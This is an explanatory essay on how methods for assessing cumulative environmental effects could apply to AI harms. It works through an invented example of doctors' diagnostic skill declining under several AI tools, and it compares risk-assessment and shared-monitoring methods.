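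Psychological harm to users is hard to separate from harm to other people. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) include damage to relationships among the emotional harms of AI and argue that assessors need frameworks for cumulative effects. If a chatbot makes a user less willing to apologise, for example, that change can also hurt a friend who never used the chatbot. An assessor who covered psychological harm properly would eventually have to study some people outside the conversation.

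A harm can also be left out of "safety" without being ignored. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, asks whether air pollution is a matter of car safety. In the United States, one agency regulates how cars protect people in a crash and another regulates exhaust emissions, and manufacturers have to satisfy both. The narrow definition of safety does no damage there because the second agency covers pollution.

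Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more of the effort into society. They expect AI to be transformative, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They favour many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience could matter soon in infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to critical US infrastructure faster than people are learning to guard against the risks. An electricity company could respond by keeping enough trained staff to run its network without AI.

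In the example of the polluted lake, resilience means making the lake clear faster. If it cleared fast enough, the fish would live and nobody would have to work out which factory was to blame. Resilience can therefore replace some of the work of tracing causes, which helps when thousands of companies and customers contribute to a harm. But somebody would still have to measure the pollutant to know whether the lake was clearing fast enough, and taxpayers might end up paying for the recovery while developers kept the profits.

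The argument for looking more widely is that harm often comes from how the parts of a system interact. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, so the analysis has to include where people use it, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. The Knight essay gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, where rebuilding after the levees failed concentrated on a $14.5 billion flood-control system. That system did not fix the weakened public services and other decaying infrastructure that had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

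The essay recommends that policymakers map the parts of the system that contribute to a harm, and that organisations using AI assess their own uses rather than systemic risks. It also recommends involving outside experts, because companies tend to fit new duties into their existing routines. Its disagreement with Fearnley and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first seems. Neither would require an individual company to investigate without limit, but the essay still calls for policymakers to look beyond what each company assesses.

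### What wide review costs

Critics of environmental review have striking examples of the paperwork and delay it can cause. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that campaigns against heavy regulation, calculates that the Utah railway's impact statement ran to about 41 pages per mile of track. Driggs, Thomas and Granier, in *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction*, say that environmental review and litigation delayed production at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska by 17 years. All three are lawyers, and two represented a mining association in the railway case. People trying to win an argument tend to choose extreme examples, so a better guide to timing is a 2020 survey by the Council on Environmental Quality, which put the average time for a full impact statement at about four and a half years.

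None of these figures shows how much of the time or length came from studying indirect effects. Some of it came from fear of losing in court. The Foundation complains that a judge could fault a statement for old data or for one missing alternative, and the Supreme Court described "litigation-averse agencies" that wrote ever longer documents to protect themselves. An agency in that position has reason to add pages on everything, including direct effects. In Finch, by contrast, the extra work was one estimate by a standard method, which the council produced during the case. A review can therefore cover distant effects without being long, if the assessor knows which ones count. In 2023 Congress limited most full impact statements to two years and 150 pages, not counting appendices.

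Narrow review also has drawbacks, which may appear much later. Giltrow (2022), one of Blueberry's lawyers, writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that Blueberry had warned the government about accumulating damage for more than 20 years before the judgment. Adkins reports in *BC Supreme Court Declares Breach of Treaty 8* that the trial took 160 days and involved thousands of pages of evidence. The province had assessed permits without adequately accounting for the total damage, which only postponed the wider inquiry until much of the land was gone.

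For AI, delay is a stronger objection than length. Developers replace their models within months, so even a two-year review would usually end when few people still used the model. A four-week trial with users could be finished before a release, but a study of trainee hiring could change only later models.

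## Methods for assessing cumulative effects, applied to AI

Environmental assessors largely agree on how to assess cumulative effects, though they often do it badly. The agreed method is to start with something that could be harmed, such as a fish population, and work back to everything that affects it. AI assessors could do the same with a profession's skill or the public's trust, although several steps are harder for these than for a fish population.

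### The steps of a good assessment

In an example from Duinker and Greig, a company wants to build a power plant on a river bank. The plant's water intake would trap fish, and its outflow would warm the river. The fish also face pollution from upstream and many anglers every weekend.

The assessor begins by choosing the valued components, here the fish. Under the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023), assessors should include any component that the project is likely to harm after safeguards, however slightly, so they can't leave out the fish just because the plant would kill only a few. The rule works less well when a project does no harm by itself. If two projects harm the fish only together, by drawing on the same stream, each assessor could leave the fish out. Tracking the water flow as well as the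 fish would avoid this mistake.

The boundaries of an assessment should depend on the component being assessed, so an assessor would study the whole stretch of river the fish use, even if the plant occupies only a few hectares. *Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Blakley, Duinker and colleagues, 2017), a two-page guide for the International Association for Impact Assessment, recommends a separate area for each component and a period that lasts at least until the company has dismantled the project and restored the site. It also recommends reconstructing past trends, so that earlier losses count.

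Assessors next list every pressure on the fish, including future ones. Canada's policy requires them to count future projects that are "certain", such as those with permits. They should generally also count "reasonably foreseeable" projects, such as those whose sponsors have publicly announced plans to apply for a permit. This leaves out plans that companies keep secret, so Duinker and Greig would require sponsors to share their plans. They would also have assessors compare several possible futures.

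The assessor then estimates how the pressures combine and compares the total with a limit, such as the smallest population that can sustain itself. Blakley, Duinker and colleagues recommend judging a project's effects "in addition to" those of other actions, and warn against judging them "compared to" those of other actions. AI developers make that comparison when they justify a release by pointing to a rival's model.

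Finally, somebody has to monitor the fish and respond if the forecast was wrong. Often the sponsor can't fix the problem alone. A power company, for example, can't limit fishing. Under Canada's policy, the sponsor should then name whoever has the authority to act and report what that party has promised to do.

These steps are hard to carry out. *From the Working Face* (2025), a set of slides by Nine Degrees Consulting on improving Canadian practice, says that official guidance still needs clearer boundaries and clearer rules on which other projects to count.

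### Regional and strategic assessment

A company that wants to build one power plant is poorly placed to study a whole river. In a *regional assessment*, a public body studies an area and its likely development before anyone judges individual projects there. A *strategic assessment* does the same for a plan or policy, such as the expansion of a city. The Danish Energy Agency, for example, commissioned a study of the combined effects of offshore wind farms in Denmark and neighbouring countries while planning new ones. Duinker and Greig think governments should be responsible for such studies and could recover the cost from companies that use the results.

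There is little evidence that regional assessment works better. Bonnell (2025), in *Regional Assessments*, calls it the better way to assess cumulative effects, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested in practice whether the findings influence later project reviews. Bonnell heads research on the subject at Canada's assessment agency, which makes the acknowledgment somewhat more credible. In Canada, the environment minister decides whether to hold a regional assessment, and Olagunju and colleagues point out that the law doesn't say how later reviews should use the results.

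Public bodies can also overlook cumulative effects. *Cumulative effects in SEA of spatial plans* (Bragagnolo, Geneletti and Fischer, 2012) reviewed 20 strategic assessments of land-use plans, ten from England and ten from Italy. EU law required these assessments to cover cumulative effects, and experts had recommended all 20 as examples of good practice, yet only five addressed cumulative effects explicitly, four of them English. England had much more official guidance than Italy, which may explain the difference, but ten reports from each country are too few to be sure.

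Assessors can set a wide boundary and still ask the wrong question. *Cumulative effects in strategic environmental assessment* examined Danish mining plans and found that they covered a large enough area and a long enough period. But the planners focused on reducing the total pressure from mining and paid less attention to how much pressure from all sources the environment could take. A regulator who studied every AI model on the market but no other sources of harm would make the same mistake.

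Melbourne's expansion shows that commitments made in an assessment may not be kept. In 2010 the Australian government endorsed a plan that let the city build over grassland and woodland. In return, the state of Victoria would create a 15,000-hectare grassland reserve and a 1,200-hectare woodland reserve by 2020 (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, *Follow-up*). The Victorian Commissioner for Environmental Sustainability's *Strategic Audit of the Implementation of Melbourne Strategic Assessment Conservation Outcomes* (2024) found that by October 2024 the state had secured about a quarter of the grassland reserve and none of the woodland reserve. The area of the grassland reserve where rangers did work such as weed control fell from about 2,000 hectares in 2018 to 185 in 2023, and the grassland deteriorated.

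One advantage of the scheme is that the law requires an audit every two years, whereas follow-up of single projects is often weak. But nobody knows how much grassland would have survived if officials had judged each housing estate separately. Researchers also disagree about what would count as success. Zhang, Kørnøv and Christensen reviewed 39 papers in *A historical review of the cumulative science in SEA effectiveness* and found that different schools of thought meant different things by an "effective" strategic assessment.

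### How pressures combine

Ecologists usually test a pair of pressures with four groups: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose 100 fish survive with neither pressure, 80 with pollution alone and 90 with warmer water alone. Pollution reduces the number of survivors by 20 and warming by 10, so if the effects simply add, 70 fish should survive both.

| Survivors with both pressures | Name for the combination | Meaning |
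|---|---|---|
| 70 | Additive | The separate effects add up. |
| 60 | Synergistic | The pressures do more harm together than addition predicts. |
| 75 | Antagonistic | They do less harm together than addition predicts. |
| 105 | Reversal | The combined effect goes in the opposite direction. |

If *C* is the result with neither pressure, *A* and *B* are the results with each pressure alone, and *I* is the result with both, the interaction is *I* − *A* − *B* + *C*. For example, if 100 fish survive with neither pressure, 80 with the first alone, 90 with the second alone and 60 with both, the interaction is 60 − 80 − 90 + 100 = −10. Ten fewer fish survive than adding the two separate effects would predict.

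Whether a combined effect is classed as synergistic or antagonistic depends on the model used to predict it. A multiplicative model assumes that pollution leaves 80 of 100 fish alive and warming leaves 90% of those, for a total of 72. If 71 fish survived, the combination would be synergistic under this model but antagonistic under the additive model, which predicts 70.

Experiments have found that pressures on an ecosystem can combine additively, synergistically (more than the sum of their separate effects) or antagonistically (less than the sum). *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* combined 171 studies, of which 26% found additive effects, 36% synergistic and 38% antagonistic. Jackson, Loewen and colleagues, in *Net effects of multiple stressors in freshwater ecosystems*, found that only 28% of responses were synergistic, while 41% were antagonistic,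 16% additive and 15% reversed. They suggest that a strong pressure can leave little for a weaker one to damage, and that organisms which survive one pressure may tolerate another better.

Other reviews disagree about which pattern is most common. *A meta-analysis of multiple stressors on seagrasses* (Stockbridge, Jones and Gillanders, 2020) found mostly additive effects and no clear way to predict the exceptions. *Quantifying synergistic interactions* (Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg, 2023) used a multiplicative model to examine 1,064 combinations of chemicals and parasites in insects and related animals, and found that synergy was the most frequent result. But synergy was more common in experiments where many animals died even when exposed to neither pressure, so experimental design accounts for some of the synergy.

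The high counts of additive effects are also less reassuring than they look. In *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions*, Burgess, Jackson and Murrell (2022) calculated that an experiment with four samples per group can detect only very large interactions, of about two standard deviations. Many experiments are about that small, so researchers often report an effect as "additive" when they couldn't have detected a smaller interaction. Burgess and colleagues suspect that most experiments need at least 20 samples per group.

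Most of these experiments tested only two pressures. In the marine studies, adding a third pressure changed the interaction in two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies. An assessor dealing with many pressures therefore can't rely on any one rule and should calculate the total effect under several rules.

### A worked example: doctors' diagnostic skill

Suppose a health system employs 2,000 doctors and uses a model that reads scans and a diagnostic chatbot, each from a different vendor. A third vendor has announced an AI assistant that will write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. The colonoscopy study suggested that doctors might lose skill when they use such tools, though it couldn't show that AI was the cause. All the numbers that follow are invented.

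**Valued component.** The assessor tracks the share of a standard set of difficult cases that doctors diagnose correctly without AI. Trainees get a separate score because an overall average could hide that they never learned the skill.

A vendor's contract may cover one hospital for three years. The assessor sets wider boundaries for the assessment, covering the whole health system for ten years, because doctors move between hospitals and take many years to train.

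**Past condition.** Doctors scored 83% in 2016, 81% in 2022 and 79% in 2026. Half of the decline came before the health system bought any of these tools, so AI can't have caused all of it.

The assessor expects four pressures to cause losses over the next five years: 4 points from the scan reader, 3 from the chatbot, 1 from the planned assistant and 2 from cuts to supervised training. The planned assistant belongs on the list because its vendor has announced it, and the training cuts belong there even though they have nothing to do with AI.

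**Combination.** If the effects add up, the score will fall by 10 points to 69%. Whether they add up depends on which patients the tools help with. Suppose each doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients a year and each tool helps with 300 of them. If all three tools help with the same 300, the doctor still diagnoses 700 unaided. If they help with different patients, the doctor has only 100 left to practise on. The tools might then lower the score by 5 points in the first case and 12 in the second, and the final score would be 72% or 65%.

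The health system makes 100,000 diagnoses a year, and in 5,000 of them the tools are unavailable. At a score of 79%, doctors would get 1,050 of those 5,000 wrong. The health system sets a limit of 1,500 wrong diagnoses, which corresponds to a score of 70%. If the effects add up, the score will fall to 69%, although no single pressure would have taken it below 75%. Without the planned assistant, which has the smallest effect, the score would be 70% and still within the limit.

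**Adjustment and monitoring.** The health system could make doctors record their own diagnosis before the chatbot or the assistant shows one. If this halved the 4-point loss from those two tools, the score would stay at 71%. The health system could check this by testing 200 randomly chosen doctors each year. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, the margin of error is about 1.4 points for each year's average and about 2 points for the change from one year to the next. A decline of 2 points a year would therefore take two years to distinguish clearly from chance.

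What would help also depends on how the tools overlap. Switching one off raises the number of unaided diagnoses from 100 to 400 if the three tools cover different patients, but gives doctors no extra practice if they all cover the same patients, because the other two still cover them.

### Who has the data

Vendors could supply some of this information, but most of it would have to come from hospitals or a regulator:

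| Step | What a vendor may hold | What only a hospital or regulator could gather |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Which doctors use its tool | Where doctors work over their careers |
| Past condition | Little from before its tool arrived | Old scans and notes, with the diagnoses that later proved correct |
| Pressures | How often doctors accept the tool's answer, and its own release plans | Rivals' tools and plans, staffing and training hours |
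| Combination | Trials of its own tool | Which patients' cases involve more than one tool |
| Limit | How often its service fails | How much harm missed diagnoses cause |
| Monitoring | When it updated the model | Doctors' scores without AI |

A vendor may know even less if the hospital runs the model on its own computers. The vendor's records also show how often doctors agree with the tool, which doesn't measure their skill. Doctors might agree more often because the tool has improved, because they have learned from it, or because they have stopped thinking for themselves.

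### Where the method breaks down

The limit is a choice about acceptable harm. Duinker and Greig think that consulting the people affected can work well to set limits for social and cultural components, but not for biological ones, where a real threshold exists whatever people prefer. Doctors' skill may have both kinds of limit. The health system will tolerate the 1,500 errors, but there may also be a point that nobody has identified at which too few experienced doctors remain to teach the next generation.

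Measuring the tools' combined effects would also take a very large experiment. Three tools that can each be on or off give eight combinations. The ecologists' rough minimum is 20 replicates per combination, so the trial would need 160 hospital departments. Five tools would need 640. Vendors would probably update their models before the trial ended.

An assessment's conclusion can depend on which component the assessor tracks. Suppose doctors get 90% of diagnoses right with AI, but their unaided accuracy has fallen from 79% to 69%. If the tools work in 95,000 of 100,000 cases, the doctors would make 9,500 errors in those cases and 1,550 in the other 5,000. The total of 11,050 is just over half of the 21,000 errors they would make without any AI at the original 79%. An assessor who tracked correct diagnoses would report a large improvement, while one who tracked unaided skill would report a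 breach of the limit. The assessment should include both, since the lost skill would matter greatly if a cyberattack shut down all the tools for a month.

### Methods proposed for AI

Four methods could do parts of this work:

| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Rare chains of failures, and the total risk from one system | Experts' time | A workbook is available |
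| Pathway modelling | Routes to harm that capability tests miss, but not their size | Analysts' time | One paper applies it to six catastrophic risks |
| Evaluation over many conversations | Gradual changes in the users of one model | Several weeks, and tens of thousands of dollars for a trial with people | Universities and OpenAI have run trials |
| Shared monitoring | Harm that several companies' tools cause together | Common measures, privacy protection and somebody to run it | Drug regulators use it |

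Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a series of failures is to cause an accident, such as damage to a nuclear reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose models. Assessors list a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and look for hazards that each could create. They trace the routes from the system to harm in society and also work backwards from the harm. For each route, they estimate likelihood and severity and write down their assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates in a report card.

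For the health system, one route might start with the scan reader failing, continue through doctors who can no longer read scans well, and end with missed cancers. The method could therefore include a slow loss of skill as a step toward a sudden disaster. It also estimates absolute risk, which avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release.

Its main weakness for assessing cumulative harm is that its estimates are wide. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as ones spanning a factor of ten, because nobody has good data on rare AI disasters. A yearly risk that grew from 2 in 10,000 to 5.2 in 10,000 over ten releases, a 2.6-fold increase, could stay in the same band throughout. The work is also slow. If three experts each spent two hours on every one of 300 routes to harm, they would need 1,800 hours in total, or about a year of one person's work. As of February 2026,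 the use of established risk-management methods for frontier AI was still "comparatively limited", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which Wisakanto co-wrote.

Pathway modelling is simpler, because analysts only have to draw the steps from a hazard to a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* combines this with seven questions about each risk: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether people or AI systems act, how many agents are involved, whether the path is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm follows from an earlier effect. For example, help with a biological weapon is intentional and linear, while the loss of doctors' skill is neither. According to the paper, researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as political instability after mass unemployment.

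Two analysts might answer the questions differently. The paper classes the harm from biological weapons as mainly confined to those directly involved, although most victims would have had no part in the attack. A flowchart can also show only that a harm is possible. It is most useful at the start of an assessment, when the assessor needs to know which pressures and components to measure. The EU's Code of Practice includes a similar technique called risk modelling.

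Tests over many conversations can measure some of the links in such a flowchart. A developer could randomly assign some doctors to use a diagnostic chatbot for a month and then test them all without it. Simulated users are faster and cheaper, but they can't show whether real doctors lose skill. Most such trials have tested a single company's model, so they can't show what happens when people use several.

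Shared monitoring is the only one of the four designed for that problem. The US Food and Drug Administration already has such a system, Sentinel, for detecting the side effects of medicines. Insurers and hospitals keep their own patient records, run the same query on them and send back only the results. AI developers could do the same with their usage logs, and a regulator could add up the totals without seeing any conversations.

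Totals from developers still wouldn't show how many doctors use more than one tool. If two vendors each reported 1,200 users among the health system's 2,000 doctors, anywhere from 400 to 1,200 doctors could be using both. Only records that link each doctor to every tool they use could narrow that range, and those records would need stronger privacy protection. Vendors also have little reason to volunteer data that might show their product harming doctors' skills. Queensland's groundwater scheme avoided this problem by making companies pay for regular forecasts of their combined effect. A health regulator could similarly make shared reporting a condition of selling diagnostic AI to hospitals.
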